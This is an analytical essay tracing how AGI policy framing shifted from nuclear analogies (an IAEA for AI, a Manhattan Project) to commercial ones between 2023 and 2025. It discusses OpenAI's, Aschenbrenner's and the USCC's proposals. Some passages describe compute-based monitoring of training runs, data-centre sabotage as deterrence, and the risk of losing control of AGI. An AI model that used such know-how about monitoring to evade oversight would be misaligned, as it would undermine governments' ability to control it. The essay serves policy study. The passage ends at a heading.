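# From nuclear weapon to commercial technology: how the framing of AGI shifted, 2023-2025

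## The nuclear comparison, the commercial comparison, and the policies they imply

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Since 2023 American officials, companies and researchers have argued over what kind of technology it would be, largely by comparing it to other technologies. In 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, proposed an agency for the most powerful AI systems, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast a government AGI project like the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The same year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended such a project. By 2025 the government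 was mostly promoting data centres and the export of American AI.

Each comparison implies a policy. People who compare AI to uranium will want to count and guard it, while those who compare it to electricity will want firms to build it and customers to use it.

### AGI, superintelligence and general-purpose technology

People who use the term AGI disagree about what it means. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites December 2024 reporting that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that AGI would arrive when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult on the kinds of tests psychologists give people. A system could therefore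 meet the profit threshold without qualifying as AGI under this definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the models of 2024 and 2025 fell short of the psychological standard because they combined strong knowledge with serious gaps in abilities such as long-term memory.

Much of the fear behind the nuclear comparison concerns superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field) rather than AGI, though speakers often don't distinguish between the two. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that AI is a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy, like electricity. They disagree about whether it is also something more dangerous.

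### What people borrow from nuclear history

The nuclear comparison covers any argument that governments should build, govern or fear advanced AI as they did nuclear technology. But governments did several incompatible things with nuclear technology between 1942 and 1970, and a speaker can cite any of them as a model for AI. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, calls the analogy "not monolithic" in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works.

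The Manhattan Project is the precedent for a state crash programme. It began officially on 13 August 1942, according to the Nuclear Museum, and tested a bomb in July 1945. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work* gives a peak workforce of 130,000 and spending of $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Applied to AI, the precedent means public money, central direction and tight security. But AI differs greatly in that private firms lead and largely fund the research, so a government cannot count on secrecy or direct control. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, brought together more than 60 people from nuclear and AI policy. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), puts the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion (presumably in today's dollars) and current investment in AI data centres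 at over $400 billion. Several participants complained that talk of a Manhattan Project obscures the role of private firms.

Scientists on the project set a second precedent, that builders are responsible for what they build. Some of them founded FAS in November 1945. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, helped design a scheme for international control in 1946 and chaired a government panel on disarmament in 1952 and 1953, as NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021) recounts. In *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw?* (2025), the defence analyst Iskander Rehman hears the atomic scientists' anguish in the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI. This precedent gives little policy guidance, because it obliges scientists to speak up but leaves open what they should ask for. Oppenheimer's career can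 be cited to support either building the weapon or restraining it.

The 1946 scheme went much further than inspection. Oppenheimer and his colleagues proposed an Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly over most major areas of atomic energy, including the plants and materials needed for a bomb. President Truman's negotiator, Bernard Baruch, added penalties that no country could veto and presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied that a ban on nuclear weapons must come before controls. Neither side gave way, and the Soviet Union abstained from the vote on the plan on 31 December. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the Baruch Plan as a dead letter by early 1947. The United States had insisted on keeping its bombs until the controls worked, which Moscow saw as an attempt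 to freeze the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose work Hatz reviews, draw the lesson for AI that a rival will not accept as fair a proposal that locks in one nation's advantage.

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949 and a thermonuclear one in August 1953. In October 1953 President Eisenhower approved a strategy that relied on a large nuclear force to deter attack. Over his eight years in office the American stockpile grew from 1,005 weapons to more than 20,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*. The best-known AI version of deterrence is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", from Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in which each power holds back from a bid for sole control of superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage the data centres. This requires rivals to notice the bid in time, and Rehman doubts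 that they would. American and British aircraft caught radioactive debris from the 1949 test in paper filters, but in Rehman's view nothing comparable would reveal the first superintelligence.

On 8 December 1953, two months after approving the deterrence strategy, Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations. He proposed an international agency to hold and distribute nuclear material for civil use. In August 1954 Congress changed the law so that American companies could export nuclear technology to countries that promised not to make weapons with it. The motive was partly competitive, since officials feared that Moscow would soon offer the same help and win over the developing world. The safeguards on these exports were weak. India received more than $93 million in loans and grants between 1954 and 1974, and in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device that American technology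 and materials had helped it make. Yet the Arms Control Association also credits the programme with the idea of safeguards and the norm against the spread of weapons, and lists Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea among the places where that system later detected and stopped diversion. Atoms for Peace is hard to classify as either a "nuclear" or a "commercial" model for AI policy, because it promoted exports to counter a rival's influence but attached conditions to them.

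The IAEA, the agency that Eisenhower proposed, was founded on 29 July 1957 to "promote and control" the atom, in the words of its *History*. It started slowly. The first facility under its safeguards was a Japanese research reactor in 1959, and the first inspection took place in Norway in 1962, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Inspectors essentially work as accountants, tallying the nuclear material in a country and checking that none is missing. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar who wrote a background paper for the FAS meeting, explains why this method is hard to copy for AI. Physics determines roughly how much enriched uranium or plutonium a bomb needs, so the IAEA can define a "significant quantity". No such figure exists for computing power, because data, training methods and design also determine how dangerous a model is.

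The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) greatly expanded the inspectors' job. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect on 5 March 1970, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Treaty on the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 kept their weapons and agreed to pursue disarmament. All other parties agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, kept the right to civil nuclear energy and accepted IAEA checks. The treaty now has 191 parties but is under strain. Its 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without agreement, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The AI counterpart is a limit on who may have the most capable systems, usually imposed by controlling access to the advanced chips that train them.

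### The commercial comparison at its strongest

The commercial comparison treats AI as a widely useful product, like electricity or the internet, for firms to build and sell. The most careful statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that it will change the economy over decades. The word does not mean minor, since they also count electricity as normal.

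"AI as Normal Technology" separates steps that talk of AGI tends to merge. Researchers invent a method, firms turn it into products, and people and organisations adopt the products and rearrange their work around them. Each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Electric dynamos brought little measurable gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

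Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds however fast AI methods improve. A leap in what models can do is therefore not evidence against it, though a leap in adoption for consequential work would be. They call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They think power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters, and that people with AI tools gain power too.

They argue that accidents with civilian AI should be compared to accidents at nuclear power stations, not to bombs. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but never raced in the same way to build reactors, because an unsafe reactor mostly harmed the country that built it. Their analysis excludes military AI, which is a large omission in a debate about whether AI is like nuclear weapons.

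"AI as Normal Technology" favours resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks, for example through better cyberdefence, screening of synthetic DNA orders and early-warning systems. It rejects nonproliferation, which would limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI through export controls, licences or a ban on models that anyone can download. It argues that the knowledge is already widespread, that costs keep falling, and that restriction would leave a few firms in control, so one leak or flaw could do damage everywhere. The paper admits that the choice is a gamble. Open release spreads power if AI is normal, but it could make a superintelligence harder to contain if that view is wrong.

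The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's economics but rejected their view of the dangers, arguing that AI develops risky abilities its makers do not foresee. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), concedes that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker need not wait for a company to reorganise. On security, they argue instead that defenders can keep up if governments invest. They also think nuclear limits were enforceable and AI limits would not be, because bombs depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get around, whereas rivals can match the leading models within months. The comparison with electricity is therefore strongest on jobs and growth, and it needs separate arguments to address attacks, the main concern of the nuclear comparison.

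| | Nuclear comparison | Commercial comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds | A government, or an international authority | Private firms |
| Who may own | A few states, or one shared body | Anyone who can buy or download it |
| What the state controls | Materials, sites, knowledge and exports | Particular uses, and liability for harm |
| What counts as failure | Spread to a rival, or a single catastrophe | Slow adoption, concentrated power, unequal gains |

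The right-hand column leaves room for a good deal of regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor call regulation versus adoption a false choice, and they worry about inequality and lost jobs. An official who wants only to sell more AI can use their comparison of AI to electricity and ignore these concerns.

### What survives of the nuclear comparison

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful despite the usual objection that AI is too different. Hatz lists the main differences: AI is software, which changes fast and is hard for inspectors to see; private companies lead its development, whereas states led the bomb's; and no event has given governments a shared view of its danger, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons in 1945.

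Hatz found the 43 works by searching the preprint server arXiv, two academic databases and the open web for English-language publications, screening titles, abstracts and introductions, and following up reference lists. Works qualified if they were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that did not engage properly with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation, or only proposed extending existing agreements to cover AI weapons. The remaining works cover four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. These selection rules favour authors who thought nuclear history useful, so the review is better evidence of how scholars use the analogy than of how many find it convincing.

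Three of those uses do not require AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike. The comparison provides vocabulary, because deterrence theory has precise terms for rivalry between powers, including terms for where AI departs from the nuclear case. It can also warn of problems by revealing differences, as when scholars conclude that IAEA-style inspection would be difficult to apply to software. Finally, it makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) can propose international control of AI partly because governments once gave serious thought to handing atomic energy to an international body.

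This is a fair defence of the scholarship, but a weaker one of politicians who call for an "IAEA for AI" or a new Manhattan Project. They are proposing institutions, for which the differences between AI and nuclear technology matter. Some researchers propose to get round those differences by controlling chips, which are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and a stolen copy of a trained model has no real nuclear equivalent.

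### Three ways a framing can shift

A change in the favoured comparison sometimes, but not always, means that people have changed their minds. During the Second World War, the physicist Niels Bohr persuaded Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two officials who oversaw the bomb project, that secrecy should give way to international control. Evidence of such a shift has to come from the same person or body, before and after it.

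In other cases, people with different views come to power. Eisenhower succeeded Truman in January 1953, and within two years the United States had moved from strict nuclear secrecy to exports. Even here, the new president may not have caused the change, since the Arms Control Association attributes it largely to Soviet progress, which any president would have faced.

Policy can also change while the words used to describe it stay the same. The United States sought "international control" both before and after Baruch took over the negotiations, but his version added penalties that could not be vetoed, and Moscow would not give up its veto. Governments also sometimes adopt new vocabulary and keep their old rules. To tell whether policy has changed, one has to look beyond speeches to budgets, export rules and who has the authority to stop a project.

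## 2023: calls for an international agency like the IAEA

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did more than anyone to publicise the idea of an IAEA for AI. In May 2023 he told the US Senate that the IAEA's creation was a precedent for regulating a new technology, as the historian Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. On 22 May he and two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a fuller proposal, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which covered systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

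### What OpenAI proposed

The founders wanted an international authority over any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute (the processing power used to train and run a model), but they gave no figure. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who later worked out the idea in detail, argues for using compute in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Compute is a cruder measure than capability, which is what people worry about, but a regulator can check compute in advance, while developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. By then governments were converging on a threshold of around 10^26 operations for extra scrutiny.

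Above the threshold, the authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model and how they secured it. Its power over deployment would go beyond the IAEA's, since IAEA inspectors do not decide whether a power company may switch on a reactor.

The founders wrote that tracking compute and energy use could "go a long way" towards making the scheme workable. In the same post, they argued that nobody could reliably stop superintelligence, because the cost of building it falls every year and the number of builders is growing fast. But if costs keep falling, projects will eventually need less conspicuous data centres, and the founders didn't explain how inspectors would still detect them.

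As a first step, companies could voluntarily adopt parts of what the agency might one day require. Individual countries could then write those parts into their own rules. The agency would focus on existential risk, leaving national governments to decide questions such as what an AI may say.

For models below the threshold, OpenAI used the commercial comparison. It wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to develop these models without licences or audits, and it described the risks of existing systems as "commensurate with other Internet technologies". ChatGPT, which OpenAI was then selling, therefore fell below the threshold. This was convenient for the company, though any threshold leaves some systems below it. OpenAI was using both the nuclear and commercial comparisons from the start, so the commercial one did not first appear in 2025 as a replacement for the nuclear one.

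The post also suggested that major governments could set up a joint project that existing AI efforts would join. Fortune (2023) reported that in September 2023 Altman expressed sympathy for the view that something like OpenAI ought to be a government project.

### What the extinction statement and Guterres asked for

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "[m]itigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks to society such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Hinton and Bengio among the signatories. More than 350 people signed, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023).

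The signatories asked only for attention, which probably made it easier for people who favored different remedies to sign. They did not claim that AI was as dangerous as nuclear weapons, or that the same institutions would suit both. But the press release's headline described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War" and left out pandemics. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that AI's developers had declared it an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war".

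At a briefing about disinformation on 12 June, a reporter asked Guterres about AI. He said he "would be favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, according to the United Nations transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. He liked the IAEA because it was a solid, knowledge-based institution with some regulatory functions, "even if limited". But he said only member states could create such a body, and on his own authority he promised an advisory group. He also doubted that fixed rules could keep pace with AI, and preferred codes of conduct that governments, companies and scientists would keep revising. The institution he supported was weaker than the one OpenAI had described.

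Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, raised the idea of an international AI agency like the IAEA with President Biden in June 2023 and hoped to house it in Britain, according to Foreign Policy's *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (2023). The article judged that building such an agency in time was "likely a pipe dream".

### Oppenheimer as warning, self-description and publicity

After Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* opened in July 2023, comparisons between AI developers and the physicist became more common. These comparisons are weaker evidence of support for international control than they seem.

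Altman's best-known nuclear comparisons predate the proposal by four years. A New York Times profile, reprinted by the NZ Herald (2023), describes a 2019 dinner at which he likened OpenAI to the Manhattan Project in its "level of ambition" and paraphrased Oppenheimer: "Technology happens because it is possible." He also worried aloud that evening about serious harm from AI, but the comparison was about the size of OpenAI's ambitions, and the paraphrase suggests that somebody will build the technology whatever anyone decides. NDTV's *Open AI CEO Feels 'Oppenheimer' Failed To Inspire Children To Be Physicists* reported a lighter comment, that he had hoped the film *Oppenheimer* would inspire children to become physicists and that it "really missed the mark on that".

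In an interview with Mecklin (2023), editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the director Christopher Nolan said that he doesn't make films to send a message, but that he made *Oppenheimer* partly to restate the danger of nuclear weapons. They did not discuss AI, but at a panel after a New York screening that month, Nolan said that leading AI researchers "literally refer to this – right now – as their Oppenheimer moment". Rolling Stone UK's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an ‘Oppenheimer moment’* reports that he also linked this to Hollywood's labour disputes, in which AI was an issue, and argued that innovators must remain accountable. His account of what researchers say may well be accurate, but it is second-hand, and he gave it while promoting a film.

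Michael Nielsen, a scientist who had worked on AI and at Los Alamos, gives more direct testimony. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (2023), a talk to an audience that included many AI workers, he described meeting people who feared what they were building, and compared them to the Manhattan Project's scientists. His evidence is anecdotal, but the people he described were not promoting a film.

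Noema's *An ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ For The Progenitors Of AI* compares a June 2023 speech by Altman, who urged AI scientists in Beijing to collaborate on governing AI, to Oppenheimer's calls later in life for cooperation with adversaries to control nuclear weapons. Of these uses of Oppenheimer, this one is the most relevant to the proposed agency, which could do little without China.

### Do states agree on the danger?

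In June 2023, the British policy institute Chatham House published *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, an early rebuttal by the security researchers Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis. They traced the IAEA to the fear of nuclear war after Hiroshima, but saw "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic or existential risk from AI. They preferred a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research but does not carry out inspections. They also wanted national regulators to approve AI products in stages, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

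Belfield replies that the main powers already agreed that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that testing would settle much of the remaining disagreement. Government institutes would measure, for example, how far a model helped someone make a biological weapon, and states could argue over results instead of speculation. This is a sensible way to gather evidence, but it assumes that a lack of evidence is what holds governments back. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) attributes the failure of international AI governance not to a lack of foresight but to the political economy of AI, which makes coordination "close to impossible". It advises preparing for an AI-driven crisis and working out now how to coordinate afterwards. In effect, this means planning for an equivalent of Hiroshima, which Afina and Lewis found that AI lacked.

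States would also need to agree on what kind of danger AI poses. In February 2024, Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war (*Today's AI Threat*, summarised by Stanford University). They expected its harm to cascade unpredictably through connected systems, as disinformation erodes trust and algorithms deepen polarisation, rather than arrive all at once. They feared that the war analogy would bring back the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. If they are right, OpenAI's threshold is in the wrong place, because much of the damage would come from widely used systems that fall below it. Their argument doesn't rule out a sudden catastrophe as well, and a government could reasonably want different institutions for each kind of danger.

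### Can anyone inspect software?

Afina and Lewis also object that AI is "essentially software-based". Klyman and Piliero reply in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) that AI also depends on chips.

Belfield develops this reply furthest. He notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the items that nuclear exporters control, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. If trends held, the largest training run of 2030 would use tens of millions of top-end chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. Inspectors would monitor the training run much as they monitor the centrifuges that enrich uranium. In one technique, an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean that the chip is busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor does not need to see the content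 of the work.

Monitoring training runs does nothing to control copies of a finished model, and it depends on compute remaining the main source of progress. Belfield acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread across many sites made giant data centres unnecessary.

Another difficulty is deciding where to set the threshold. Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, observe that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even a crude weapon transforms its position. The advantage from AI grows gradually. Inspectors can enforce an arbitrary threshold, as tax offices do, but a state just below it has much less reason to stop there.

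### Has the IAEA itself failed?

In June 2023, Watson wrote in *IAEA AI model has already failed* that if the alarmists were right about AI and chose an IAEA-style solution, "then we're already doomed". Afina and Lewis are the strongest sources against Watson because they praised the agency's record even though they opposed copying it for AI. They called its safeguards "extraordinarily successful", except in Iraq in the late 1980s, and credited it with helping to reverse every violation it found except North Korea's. They counted Iran among the reversed violations "thus far", but two years later Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

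In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024), policy researcher Akash Wasil separates verification from punishment, which this argument tends to conflate. He explains that the IAEA can verify compliance but cannot punish violations. When its inspectors found Iran in breach, they reported it to the UN Security Council, and sanctions led to the nuclear deal that took effect in 2016. The United States left that deal two years later. The body that polices chemical weapons has the same weakness. It suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia's position on the Security Council protected Syria from harsher penalties.

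This is a severe problem for AI. IAEA safeguards mainly target states without nuclear weapons, but an AI agency on OpenAI's plan would have to inspect the leading developers. Most of them are in the United States and China, which both hold a veto on the Security Council. As an incentive, Belfield proposes that only states that accept inspection could import advanced chips. That might persuade a country that depends on imports, but it gives no leverage over the United States, whose companies design the chips.

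### What governments did instead

The UN set up something closer to what Afina and Lewis had recommended. Guterres appointed his advisory body in October 2023, and in September 2024 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, with a first global meeting planned for July 2026. The panel can assess evidence, but neither it nor the dialogue has the power to inspect data centres.

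American policy changed under President Trump. Biden's government had joined the early safety summits and required developers to report their largest training runs, though neither step put an American company under international inspection. Trump's government declined to sign the Paris AI summit's statement in February 2025. That September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. He said again in New Delhi in February 2026 that it would "totally reject" global governance of AI, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Yet the United States and China both signed the New Delhi summit's declaration. Brookings sees the American signature as a sign of some openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation.

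### Altman's record after 2023

In his 2023 Senate testimony, Altman also proposed a US agency to license the most capable models. On 8 May 2025, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. He had changed his position on nearly the same question. He could still have favoured an international body for later systems, but OpenAI's 2023 plan relied on individual countries to build its parts first.

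Comparisons to nuclear weapons continued into 2025. On the comedian Theo Von's podcast that July, Altman described his unease while testing GPT-5 and compared it to the Manhattan Project's scientists wondering what they had done. OpenAI released the model two weeks later, so the remark also helped advertise it.

On 19 February 2026, at the New Delhi summit, Altman again raised the idea of an international agency. "We expect the world may need something like the IAEA", he said, to coordinate AI internationally and respond quickly as circumstances change (AFP, in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation*, 2026). He now thought early superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), but the reported remarks include none of the audits, inspections or limits on deployment from 2023. Altman also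 warned that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin", and called for spreading access to it. On the same day, OpenAI announced a plan to build data centres in India with Tata Consultancy Services.

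## 2024: proposals for an American Manhattan Project for AGI

OpenAI's 2023 plan left companies to build superintelligence under an international authority. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the American government would take charge instead. His argument, in the chapter "The Project" of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, was mostly a forecast rather than a recommendation. That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to start a project of this kind.

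### Why Aschenbrenner expects the state to take over

Aschenbrenner's argument starts from military power. He thinks superintelligence would produce new weapons so quickly that a lead of a few months could decide a war, and that the whole American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He accepts that AI has civilian uses, as nuclear technology did, but he considers AGI "more like nukes than the internet".

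Aschenbrenner then argues that companies cannot keep AGI safe from spies. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. He believes that AI companies guard their weights and research secrets so badly that China could steal them. To stop a determined intelligence service, the government would have to vet researchers, monitor them constantly, move them into rooms built for classified work and physically protect the data centres. He says that security is in some sense enough to justify the project by itself. That seems too strong, because defence contractors already work under strict security rules while remaining private companies. The risk of theft supports close supervision more clearly than it supports a single national project.

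Aschenbrenner's case for a single project depends more on who would control it. He does not want a chief executive to command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world. Such a person might be able to overthrow the government, and would not need loyal employees to do it because AI would have replaced most of them. He has no faith in the boards and charters that AI companies set up to restrain themselves, which he says "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is presumably referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. The American state, by contrast, has courts, elections and generals who can refuse illegal orders. He notes that the army could already seize power, and that the country does not prevent this by letting many companies own nuclear weapons.

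This argument works well against one dominant company but less well against several rivals, which partly limit each other's power. Aschenbrenner expects the leading companies to merge, which would remove that limit and leave only the government's own institutions as a check.

The last part of Aschenbrenner's argument concerns safety under time pressure. He expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve each other. He imagines officials with ambiguous safety test results deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He argues that regulators who spend years writing standards could not handle this, and that startups under commercial pressure would handle it worse than a government would. He admits that he isn't confident the government would be competent,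 and that regulation might be appropriate if AI develops more slowly. Much of the case for the project therefore depends on a prediction about speed, and someone who expects a gradual transition can share his worries about theft and chief executives without wanting a Manhattan Project.

Aschenbrenner concludes that "some form of government AGI project" will exist by 2027 or 2028. He says this is mainly a prediction of what will happen, whether or not anyone likes it. But he also calls the project the only sane option and says it would be better to start early than late, so officials who believed his forecast would have a reason to make it come true.

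### How the project would begin, and who would run it

Aschenbrenner expects scientists to reach a consensus on AI gradually, until something frightening forces the government to act. It could be a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading labs. He compares this to the spring of 2020, when the country shut down within weeks because of Covid and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP, and to the slow start of the atomic bomb project. The physicist Leo Szilard saw early that a bomb was possible and drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. Roosevelt's committee took months to give Enrico Fermi $6,000 for research, about $135,000 in today's money. When the British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, the American committee ignored its report for months.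 The full effort began only that December.

In the introduction to his essays, Aschenbrenner suggests that the few people who see what is coming may be remembered like Szilard, Oppenheimer and Edward Teller. "The Project" includes a photograph of Oppenheimer with General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the wartime programme, and ends with "See you in the desert, friends." Most people who invoked Oppenheimer in 2023 did so as a warning, but Aschenbrenner mainly admires the atomic scientists for their foresight and sense of duty. The three men disagreed badly about what to do with their knowledge. Szilard petitioned against dropping the atomic bomb on Japanese cities, and Oppenheimer opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which Teller championed.

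The project he describes is less like the Manhattan Project than its name suggests. He considers outright nationalisation possible, but thinks the government is more likely to work with AI companies as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or to form a joint venture with them and the big cloud providers. The companies would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) agree to merge, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He wants the Senate to confirm the project's leaders, because Congress as a whole, and even the vice president, did not know about the original.

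Aschenbrenner expects private companies to sell civilian superintelligence once the dangerous period has passed, much as Boeing built the B-29 and later bombers with the military, then used what it had learned to make the 707 airliner. The government would keep the military uses. He therefore accepts much of the comparison with commercial technology, but applies it to a later period.

Aschenbrenner's plan also includes a version of the international agency that OpenAI proposed in 2023. Situational Awareness proposes that democracies pool their resources, as Britain and the United States did in a secret wartime agreement, and then make other countries an offer based on Atoms for Peace, the IAEA and the NPT. Those countries would share the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted restrictions. OpenAI had wanted inspectors to supervise the race, but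 Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win it and then set the terms. China would have much the same reasons to refuse this offer as the Soviet Union had to refuse the Baruch Plan.

### What the commission asked Congress to do

The first recommendation in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, of 19 November 2024, was that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted entirely to racing for AGI and obtaining it. The report defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, then added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first part is the ordinary meaning of AGI, but the second is closer to superintelligence, so the definition leaves unclear when the programme would have succeeded.

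One of the two specific steps the commission named was for Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and others. Companies can plan large construction projects more easily with a contract that lasts several years than with one that depends on the next annual budget.

Under the proposal, Congress would also direct the defence secretary to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The rating comes from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Suppliers must fill DX orders before those with the lower "DO" rating, and both before ordinary commercial orders. A chip manufacturer with more orders than it could fill at once would have to fill the AGI programme's first. The government normally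 reserves DX for a few top-priority programmes. A rating for the whole AI "ecosystem" could cover a huge range of goods, and the rating would then lose some of its force, because one DX order does not automatically outrank another.

All 12 members of the bipartisan commission approved the report, but it contained 32 recommendations, and the vote does not show how strongly each member supported the call for a Manhattan Project. The commission named no sum of money, a serious omission from a proposal named after one of the most expensive programmes of the Second World War. The report was current as of 11 October 2024, before Donald Trump won the election, so the idea did not originate with his second administration.

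### Is China racing for AGI?

The journalist Garrison Lovely objected soon afterwards that the commission had offered little evidence that China was racing to build AGI, and that its report contained factual errors. The report's introduction somewhat supports his point about evidence. It lists AI with chips, aviation, batteries and robotics as industries in which China seeks dominance, but does not mention AGI.

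Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the project, explained his reasoning to Axios in early 2025. He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on intelligence agencies for a warning. Preparing for surprises is reasonable, but this rule would justify a crash programme in almost any technology, whatever China was doing. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek that winter seemed to support his view, but its models were evidence of what a Chinese company could do, not of a state programme to reach AGI.

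Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, later told Congress that Chinese policymakers do not aim to achieve AGI but want to make use of AI, and are developing everything from chips to applications for that purpose (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). Chinese companies may have different ambitions, and an American crash programme might well lead the Chinese government to pursue AGI too.

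Axios also asked Kuiken about the fear that people could lose control of AGI. He replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, and that there were risks to confront along the way. That preference addresses who owns AGI, but the owner's nationality helps much less if nobody can control it.

### Would Apollo be a better model?

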